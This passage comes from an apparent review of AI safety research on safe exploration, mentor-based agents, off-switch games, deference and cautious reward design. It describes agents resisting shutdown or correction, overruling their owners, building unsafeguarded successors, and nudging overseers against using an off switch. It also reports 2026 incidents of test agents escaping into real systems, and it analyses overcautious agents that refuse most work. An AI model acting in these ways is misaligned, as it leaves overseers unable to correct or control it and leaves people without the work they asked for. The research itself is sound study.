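Several methods published in 2026 keep an agent within its budget during training as well as afterwards. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a fallback policy that is safe but not very good, which designers might obtain from old data or a simulator. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy. The agent raises this estimate where its model of the environment is uncertain. If the budget is 25 and the agent has already used 10, it goes ahead when the estimate is 12, but the fallback policy acts instead when the estimate is 16, because the total would exceed the budget.

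As the agent gathers data, the surcharge shrinks and it can do more on its own. It also practises in a learned simulation where each run ends as soon as the fallback policy would have stepped in, which teaches it to prefer plans that don't need the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. Their method performed better than competing ones on two sets of simulated tasks, and they also tested it on real hardware.

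The proof requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The fallback policy has to be safe under every model of the environment that the agent initially considers plausible, and the designers must know limits on how abruptly the environment responds to a change of action. The proof also assumes that the agent begins each episode from a new starting state, but a company's server does not reset this way. And because the budget still applies to an expected cost, the agent can stay within it while risking a rare disaster.

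Other recent methods need a similar head start. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches the edge of the constraints. With high probability, every policy the agent tries during training satisfies the constraints, but the starting policy must already satisfy them. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its agent commits no violations after an initial estimation phase, during which each policy may exceed the limit by a bounded amount. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated robots learned tasks such as air hockey with violations close to zero. The new method generally reduced violations further or kept them at a similar level, except at the start of training, when an agent knows least.

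### Letting someone else explore

If nobody can list the dangers or supply a complete fallback policy, the agent can ask a mentor, which in this literature means a trusted person or program that chooses an action for the agent on request. The mentor doesn't have to explain the choice or know the best action.

After their theorem about destruction, Cohen and colleagues present an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It either acts on its best guess or hands control to the mentor and watches. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot, and because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, the probability of a handover falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

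An experiment placed Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid containing walls, sources of reward and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7 per cent of its moves. On average over 20 runs, it collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps.

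However, Mentee's safe exploration does not make it safe overall. Even when it is not exploring, it can fall into a trap by acting on a best guess that generalises badly from what it has seen.

### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) addresses this weakness with an agent that considers several models of the world instead of relying on its best guess alone. The agent selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and it chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

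Suppose the server agent can choose between a fast and a slow clean-up, and has three models of what the fast one does. The invented values run from 0 to 1.

| Model of the fast clean-up | Probability | Value of fast | Value of slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Works with delays | 7% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Destroys the live database | 3% | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises expected value chooses the fast clean-up, which is worth about 0.87. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 does the same, because the first two models already cover 97 per cent of the probability, so it can ignore the third. If β is 0.98, it has to include the third model. The worst case for the fast clean-up is then 0, and the agent chooses the slow one.

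Such an agent would never discover anything by itself, so it also has a rule for when to ask the mentor to decide. At each step, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their posterior probabilities. It calculates how well the modelled mentor would do in that world, and asks the real mentor to decide if the result exceeds the agent's own worst case plus a random positive number. It also asks whenever its own worst case is zero, which means that every option might lead to ruin. In the example, if the modelled mentor scores 0.9, the agent's worst case is 0.6 and the random number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent asks with a probability of 15 per cent.

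Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if the designers don't know how to define that event.

The proof reverses the argument about destruction, in which the agent had to keep trying the fourth command because on some possible server the next attempt led to maximum reward. In this proof, the agent considers a world identical to the real one until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish the two worlds, so their relative probability stays the same until then. If β is high enough, the agent takes the zero-reward world into account, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

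The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior probability of its doomed copy divided by w. If w is 1 per cent and c is 1 in 1,000, designers would need to set β to 0.9999999 to guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent. They could use a lower β if they first let the mentor act alone for a while, because the agent would then start with a higher probability for the true world.

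The agent can outdo its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent will choose the better one more than half the time. But it avoids good surprises as carefully as bad ones. The design is also far too slow to run except with very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit and don't show how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

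### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues prove results with definite rates. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, never gets a reset, and may never see the same state twice. It can cope only if what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They therefore assume local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action in one state is safe there, it is probably also safe in a nearby state, with reliability falling in proportion to the distance between the two.

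The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. A prediction program guesses which action the mentor would take.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has previously asked for help, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took that action.
3. If even the nearest is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor says.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It still asks at random now and then, to improve the predictions.

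On the server, an agent that has asked about January's log files and been told to delete them can delete February's without asking, because the two cases are similar. It still asks before deleting a folder of contracts, which is unlike anything the mentor has told it to delete.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, who starts from the same state and then follows a separate course. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, it loses reward at every later step. They prove that both the agent's regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, so average regret per step falls towards zero. This also limits the chance of catastrophe. If an agent had an extra 1 per cent chance of losing everything near the start, its regret would grow by about 0.01 per step forever, so that chance has to be smaller for agents designed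 to run longer. They achieve this by setting a stricter threshold for familiarity when the agent will run for more steps.

Requests become rarer in the same sense. If they grew with the square root of time, an agent would make about 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the share would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The proven rate is slower and depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants, requests grow like

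T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, this comes to about 3 per cent of steps if n is 1, 53 per cent if n is 10, and 93 per cent if n is 100. These are upper limits, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is only barely slower than time when n is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of earlier examples so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

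A harder problem is that the agent needs a perfect measure of distance between states. Two X-rays with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably call for the same treatment, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the measure has to place them far apart. If the PocketOS agent's measure had treated the live database's storage as another test volume, the agent would have had no reason to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, a major open problem, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

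### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a result much like Cohen and Hutter's with a simpler agent. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a terrible reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of them in familiar situations and has a lot to lose in unfamiliar ones. The title refers to benefits that companies use to make leaving a job too expensive.

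Most of the time, the agent does whatever maximises its expected reward. It follows a mentor in two cases:

- If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At random moments, a mentor takes over for a stretch of time so that the agent can learn from it.

Say L is 999 and the agent would otherwise expect a perfect reward of 1. If it assigns probability p to receiving −999 forever, its expected value is 1 − 1,000p. This falls to −1 when p is 0.2 per cent, and the mentor then takes over. A larger L makes the agent hand over control at a smaller p.

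The random handovers become less frequent over time. In the schedule Ebtekar and Cohen use for their proof, the probability of starting one falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step one million. Each handover also lasts longer, so the mentors' total share of the work declines slowly. If the agent discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, mentors are still in control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion. A practical version would need a different schedule.

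Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, on all but a vanishing share of steps, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so by itself it would not count a past disaster against the agent. A separate safety theorem shows that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. An event is simple if a short program could recognise it from the record of what has happened. The required L doubles with every extra bit in that program, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger.

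Safety may therefore require many handovers, as the proven limit on their number rises in proportion to L. With L at 999, the same discounting and a prior probability of 1 per cent for the true environment, the agent might hand over for safety as many as 460,000 times before it stopped doing so. Ebtekar and Cohen present no experiments, and no computer could run the agent in its exact form. They hope that neural networks can approximate it.

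The design also offers some protection if the agent's objective is wrong. An agent that finds a strange new way to earn reward is in an unfamiliar situation, and a mentor who takes over at that point can shut it down. But the agent plans as if it will never hand over control, much as agents designed to accept shutdown plan as if they won't be shut down. It may therefore build a successor without this safeguard, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

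### What the mentor has to know

The guarantees rest on different assumptions about the mentor and the agent.

| Design | What it assumes about the mentor | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Never causes the catastrophe, and follows a policy that the agent considers possible | The true environment among the agent's models |
| Plaut and colleagues | Follows one fixed policy from a known and not too complex set | A perfect measure of distance between states |
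| Ebtekar and Cohen | No mentor ever causes the catastrophe, even after taking over partway through | The true environment among the agent's models, and a large enough L |

The advantage of these approaches over having a person block bad actions is that the mentor does not need to recognise every danger. An administrator who always lists a directory before deleting anything can protect the agent from a mistake the administrator has never thought about. But the mentor's habits have to be safe in the situations where the agent asks for help. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor has to act in whatever situation other policies have already created. An administrator who would never start moving a database during business hours may have no safe habit for finishing the job once the agent has started it.

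In the server example, the owner would be a poor mentor if they would also delete unneeded files when doing so could damage the live database. The agent could follow the owner into this trap and have no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure. In all three designs, the mentor also supplies an action as soon as the agent asks. If the owner is asleep while the disk is filling up, the agent needs another rule for what to do until the owner responds.

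### Agents that reached outside their tests in 2026

Developers more commonly make exploration safe by controlling where it happens. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not their neck. AI companies train and test agents in closed environments, which they can restore after any mistake.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly.

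OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

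The problem in these incidents lay partly in the agents' objective, not only in how they explored. The agents were not choosing commands at random. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from attempts to understand how the test's scoring worked. The agents were gathering information, as exploring agents do, but for a purpose their developers had not intended.

The incidents do show that safe training depends heavily on keeping agents inside their test environment. A company can restore its own test environment, but it can't undo a break-in at another company. Once an agent can reach real systems, it is exploring a world with traps under a training method that assumes the world can be reset. Running many agents at once raises the risk of an escape. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does is about 70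 per cent.

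## Whether an agent keeps deferring as it learns

The agents in the previous section ask for help less often as they learn, and their designers count this as success. An agent that defers because it is uncertain about its goal will also defer less as it learns. This does little harm if the agent has learned the right goal, but if it has become confident in a wrong one, it stops accepting correction when it needs correcting. Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty about the goal can make deference last or only delays its end.

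### How confidence reduces deference

In the off-switch example, where a good deletion is worth 10 and a bad one −10, the agent stops deferring once the owner is more likely to be wrong than the agent is. If p is the agent's probability that the deletion is good, with p at least 0.5, and e is the owner's error rate, the agent waits only while

e ≤ 1 − p.

Suppose the agent starts out 60 per cent sure that the deletion is good. It then finds several independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the deletion is good as if it is bad.

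| Pieces of evidence | Agent's confidence | Highest error rate it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.07% |

An owner who is wrong one time in ten loses control at the third piece of evidence, even though their judgement has not got worse. The basic off-switch game leaves out this learning from evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the human sends the robot data about their preferences, and the robot updates its beliefs before deciding whether to defer.

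The threshold is 1 − p only if a good deletion gains as much as a bad one loses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It shows that the agent's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting if the losses the human prevents outweigh the gains the human blocks.

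If a bad deletion loses 100 instead of 10, an agent that is 95 per cent sure will defer to a human who errs up to about 34 per cent of the time, instead of 5. Once it is 99.9 per cent sure, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. High stakes therefore make the agent defer for longer, but not permanently, and only if it knows how much it could lose.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an agent may have a reason to resist shutdown even before it becomes confident about its goal. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets out the argument using an agent that considers three possible goals and thinks people know which is right.

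Suppose the server agent thinks its owner wants the server arranged for speed, for low running costs or for long-term record-keeping. It starts arranging the server for speed, and the owner reaches for the stop button. The agent concludes that speed was the wrong goal and that the other two are equally likely. With invented values, its options might look like this:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
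| Continue arranging for speed | 0 |
| Compromise between low costs and record-keeping | 4 |
| Shut down and let the owner finish | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn the right goal from the owner, then pursue it | 9 |

Suppose an agent is more skilled than its owner, but only the owner knows which goal is right. If the agent had no way to learn the goal, it would shut down and leave the work to the owner. But if it can learn the goal by watching the owner, it no longer needs to leave the work to them, and it has a reason to avoid shutdown now because it expects to learn the goal later.

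The off-switch theorem does not cover this case, because the robot in its one-round game can get new information only from the human's decision. A real agent can also learn from people's messages, their files and their past decisions.

In the table, shutdown ends the agent's work for good. If the owner would only pause the agent, explain the mistake and restart it an hour later, accepting shutdown might be worth 9.5, and the agent would prefer it to resisting. Many ordinary corrections work this way. However, the agent would prefer shutdown only if it expects the restarted version to pursue something it already considers a possible goal. If the owner wants to install a goal that the agent gives zero probability, the agent will see the correction as a loss.

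Arbital discusses making the agent believe that it can't find out which goal is right. This would remove its reason to stay on and learn, but also its reason to defer. The agent defers because it thinks people act differently depending on which goal is right, so it can learn the goal by watching them. If its uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, it has no reason to defer, and once it has learned all it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining goals as if that average were a fixed goal.

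Much therefore depends on the goal the agent would settle on after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably collect. If that goal matches what people actually want, the designers have already solved the problem of giving an AI the right goal. If it doesn't, a sufficiently intelligent agent can predict which goal it will reach and will resist correction much as if it had that wrong goal from the start. It will also resist changes to how it learns, since these would lead it to a different goal.

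Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would accept advice about the colour, but objections to the paperclips would not change its goal. Arbital's entry on corrigibility gives an example with the same fault, an agent that is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more.

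To keep deferring, an agent would have to believe that its own conclusions will be worse than people's, even after accounting for this belief. But an agent that learns it has made a mistake normally corrects for it and trusts the result. Arbital compares the required belief to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that whichever of two cities they choose will be the wrong one. The entry suggests this as a research direction but doesn't offer a solution.

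### When an agent should overrule people

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that an agent should sometimes overrule people. If an agent has correctly learned what its owner wants, and knows that the owner gave an order after misreading a file name, it does more good by ignoring the order. On this view, it is unreasonable to want an agent that learns from people but never concludes that they have made a mistake.

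Smitha Milli and colleagues gave this reply a mathematical basis in 2017. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), their theorem states that an agent with the correct posterior over what the human wants never loses on average by departing from the human's recommendations. But an agent with an incorrect posterior will do the same calculation and be just as ready to act on the result.

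An agent can reach an incorrect posterior because its model leaves out a feature that people care about. Suppose the owner wants to delete all old files except contracts, but the agent models the owner's preferences using only a file's age. The agent watches the owner go through 100 old files, deleting 90 and keeping the 10 that are contracts.

The agent considers whether the owner wants old files deleted and makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, or wants them kept and makes mistakes 90 per cent of the time. If it thinks that people usually know what they are doing, it settles on the first explanation and attributes the 10 contracts to carelessness. The next time the owner tells it to keep a contract, it overrules the order. It disobeys exactly when the owner is considering something its model lacks, and another thousand decisions like these would make it more confident in its explanation.

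Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard called policy-mixing. The agent obeys every order for a set period and then checks how well its model would have predicted those orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. In the contracts example, the model predicts 90 per cent of the orders, so the safeguard works only if the designers require more than 90 per cent accuracy.

Carey shows that an agent can get a perfect score and still act badly. In one of his examples, the agent's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so the agent can't distinguish them. On the server, the owner might always archive files before deleting them, while the agent records both "archive and delete" and "delete" as "clean up". The agent would predict "clean up" every time and pass the test, then start deleting files without archiving them.

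Carey also works through an example of a programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The human knows the value of the risky action and recommends what to do. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have entered a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which makes the agent value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty agent always takes the risky action, whatever the human recommends. One time in twenty, the agent is faulty and the action is harmful. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative.

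Giving the human a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can recommend the safe alternative and shut the agent down if it does something else, which raises the average result to 0.9. But if the agent can complete the risky plan without passing through the state where the command works, it will do so, and the average becomes negative again.

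Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works even when the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. In his example, the faulty agent's uncertainty about the human's preferences gives no protection, because the error is in a part of the model that the agent treats as certain. He chose the 10 per cent figure, so the example doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

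### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that deference can fail without any programming error. In one of his examples, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so Rob is 90 per cent sure that she would like it. Booking is worth 45 on average if she would like the hotel and −5 on average if she wouldn't.

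| Rob's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book without asking | 40 |
| Ask, if Alice's answer is always right | 40.5 |
| Ask and obey, if her answer is wrong 2% of the time | 39.7 |

If Alice's answer is wrong with probability e, asking and obeying is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob stops deferring once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If gains and losses were equal, it would keep deferring until e exceeded 10 per cent. The threshold is lower in this example because a hotel Alice dislikes does far less harm than missing one she would like.

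At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel even if she said no. After a refusal, Rob thinks there is about an 84 per cent chance that she actually dislikes the hotel, but the roughly 16 per cent chance of gaining 45 still outweighs the 84 per cent chance of losing 5. An agent can therefore learn from someone without deferring to them. The theorem about free information implies that an agent never loses by listening if it can choose afterwards, but not that it will do as it is told.

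Neth also questions whether every agent will want human input. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, but such an agent may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for errors in its updating. Suppose the agent on the server is 95 per cent sure that a deletion is good, and its owner is never wrong. If the agent expects to misread more than 5 per cent of the owner's answers and act on the misreading, it expects to do better by deleting without asking.

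Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore Alice if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want. If Rob defers only when it has a suitable prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth imagines an AI that is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

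The argument shows that deference is not guaranteed, and Neth allows that an agent might still defer most of the time. He thinks this is not enough when a single mistake could be irreversible. He also assumes that AI agents can sensibly be described as following decision rules, though he notes that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to such rules.

### When each side knows something different

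As an agent works, it also learns facts about its environment that its owner may not know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version of the game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The human is perfectly rational, both players want the same outcome, and asking carries no penalty. Even so, the best joint plan sometimes requires the AI to act without asking.

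In their main example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI can see whether the code is written for an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human doesn't know which code it has. A human with the old system says no, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A human with the new system says yes. The average result over the four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4, or 1.

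The AI does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The result is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. Old code is fairly safe to run on both systems, while new code can crash the old system. The human also then learns from the AI's question that the code is new.

The AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows, including what the human wants. In this model, fully updated deference is the second case. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI always asks a human who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the AI asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking.

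Better communication can have the same effect. Suppose a server agent has one of three scripts and the owner's computer runs one of three systems, with all nine combinations equally likely. As before, the agent knows only which script it has, and the owner knows only which system the computer runs. The values are invented.

| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
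| System 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| System 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

If the agent can't say which script it has, its best plan is to ask every time. The owner then allows the script on systems 1 and 2 and stops it on system 3, which gives an average of 8/9.

Now suppose the agent can send one of two signals when it asks. It does best to use one for script A and the other for script B, so that the owner allows A only on system 1 and B only on system 2. This leaves no signal for script C, and if the agent reused one of the other two, the owner would allow C on only one system. So the agent runs C without asking, and the average rises to 11/9. With a third signal, it would go back to asking every time, and the average would be 12/9.

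Garber and colleagues prove that a single extra message can turn an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. This happens only when communication is limited, since an AI that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer. But an agent that has read 100,000 files can't fit everything it knows into a short request for approval.

The best joint plan gives the human the highest payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that an AI following it may still be a concern, because the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, an owner might object to any script running without permission, even a harmless one. They also consider a human who draws no conclusions from the fact that the AI has asked. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, so the AI may have a reason to keep the human less informed. Garber and colleagues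 leave open how often cases like these occur in practice.

### An agent that doubts its own competence

An agent that is sure of its goal may still have reasons to accept oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a human may know a crucial fact about the world that the robot lacks. *The Veto Variable* adds that the agent may expect people to catch its mistakes. It calls an agent "settled" only if the agent thinks being overruled would neither give it information about its goal nor correct its mistakes.

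Suppose the server agent is certain that the owner wants the old files deleted, and deleting them is worth 10. It also thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its command is wrong and would destroy the database, a loss of 1,000. If the owner would catch half of such errors and wrongly block 5 per cent of good commands, waiting for the owner's review prevents an expected loss of 10 and gives up an expected gain of about 0.5. The agent should wait, even though it has nothing to learn from the owner about its goal.

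An agent can keep deferring in this way even when it is no longer uncertain about the goal, but it defers less as it improves. With the same owner, the agent should stop waiting once its chance of error falls below about 1 in 1,000. It will stop too early if it overestimates its competence. For example, PocketOS's agent had no reason to wait if it mistook the live storage for part of the test environment.

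*The Veto Variable* also argues that, instead of disabling its off switch, a settled agent can make people less likely to use it, for instance by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge. On this account, even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could have an incentive to do so, unless it counts people's informed control as part of their welfare. This challenges the idea that an agent with the right goal no longer needs to be correctable. However, the argument depends on agents becoming settled, and *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are and that nobody has tested whether agents become settled about their own competence.

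### What would settle the dispute

Both sides can accept the calculations in this section. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer as long as it thinks people know something useful that it can't easily learn another way. The two sides disagree about whether the agent's confidence will be justified by the time it stops deferring.

To solve this problem in theory, researchers would need to show either that designers can write down a prior that reliably leads to the right goal, or that an agent can coherently keep distrusting its own conclusions. Designs that make an agent accept shutdown whatever it believes about its goal are meant to avoid this question.

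Researchers could also test this by training an assistant to learn a person's preferences, leaving a feature that matters to the person out of its model, and giving it a way to overrule or avoid correction. They could then check how often the person was right when the assistant overruled them. If an assistant that was 95 per cent sure turned out to be wrong in 40 per cent of those cases, its uncertainty would not have protected the person. If it kept deferring whenever its model lacked something important, the critics' examples would look less worrying.

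Such tests would be most informative for moderate levels of confidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent is wrong in no more than 1 in 1,000 of the cases where it overrules people, researchers would need about 3,000 such cases without an error. Those cases would also have to resemble the ones the agent meets later, and an important missing feature may be one the researchers themselves haven't thought of.

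## Whether a cautious agent can still do useful work

A cautious rule has to prevent harm and still leave the agent able to work. A server agent that refused every deletion would never lose a contract, but it would be useless.

Several well-known rules for cautious agents, applied strictly, make an agent refuse almost every job. Defenders of caution can reply that avoiding a disaster justifies refusing a few jobs, but that argument holds only if refusals are rare. Researchers have proposed softer versions of the rules, and the dispute is over whether these still protect against dangers that nobody foresaw.

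### Planning for the worst possible goal

Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, and it may be wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written function as evidence of what its designers wanted, not as a definition of it.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass when she writes the reward function. Rob later comes across lava, which the function doesn't cover, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

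Rob can avoid this by assuming that designers tend to write functions that work well in the situations they consider:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V measures how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the training environment, and β measures the designer's skill. Alice's training maps contained no lava, so she could have written the same function whether she feared lava or didn't mind it. Rob therefore can't infer anything about lava from her function, although he can infer that she dislikes grass.

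Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have Rob plan for the worst case, because uncertainty alone would not keep him out of the lava if he maximised his average score across the possible reward functions. He scores each path under reward functions drawn from his posterior and takes the path whose lowest score is highest. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but over models of the world instead of reward functions.

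In tests on simulated maps where lava covered 5 per cent of the ground, Rob avoided the lava much more reliably than a robot that took its reward function literally. The method also helped when Rob had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. In another test, two sensors gave conflicting readings for some squares, and Rob went to a target that both identified. These maps usually offered a route that was good under every candidate reward function, and the method runs into trouble when no such route exists.

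Suppose the server agent considers three equally likely goals.

| Option | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the old files | 10 | 8 | −1 | 5.7 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case planner does nothing. It would still do nothing if goal C had a one-in-a-million probability, as long as C remained in its set, or if the loss under C were 0.001 instead of 1.

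Larger sets of candidate goals make this worse. If an agent considers 50 candidates, and an action independently has a 5 per cent chance of scoring below zero under each, the chance that it passes is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. With 100 candidates, it is 0.6 per cent. More actions would pass in practice, because real candidates are not independent. Emptying a cache, for example, would score acceptably under nearly all of them. But adding a candidate may rule out some actions and can never make another one acceptable.

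Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that Rob avoided lava more reliably when he took the worst case separately at each step. For each dangerous terrain, the set then needs at least one candidate goal that penalises it, but no single candidate has to penalise them all. However, this version is even more cautious. Say a plan has two steps, worth 5 and −2 under one goal and −2 and 5 under another. The whole plan is worth 3 under either goal, but the step-by-step worst case is −4, so the agent rejects it.

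The agent's behaviour also depends heavily on which option scores zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the designers set one action's score to zero under every candidate objective, the agent will always choose that action unless another is better under all of them. If the starting position scores zero, Rob stays there when he is very uncertain. In their tests, the best zero point was the average of what Rob would have encountered in training. A server agent designed this way would fall back on something like its usual weekly clean-up instead of doing nothing. The researchers suspect that this worked well because the test maps resembled the training maps.

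*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little between candidate reward functions. This has the same weakness if doing nothing scores zero under every candidate, because its reward then doesn't vary at all.

Designers could let the agent ignore a few candidate goals. In the example with 50, an agent that rejected an action only if it scored below zero under more than five candidates would accept about 96 per cent of actions. But the true goal might be one of those it ignored. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones, and they expect the solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

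### Penalties for side effects

A less drastic approach is to let the agent cause side effects but make it pay for them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that might break a vase on its way across a room with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would prevent both. A penalty can deter the agent from breaking the vase, which saves it only a moment, and still allow the omelette. At each step, the agent receives

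r − β × d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues measure d by what the agent can no longer reach:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

The sum covers every state s, |S| is the number of states, b is the baseline state and c is the current one. R(x; s) is 1 if x and s are the same state, lower the longer the agent takes to get from x to s, and 0 if it can't reach s from x. This measure is called relative reachability.

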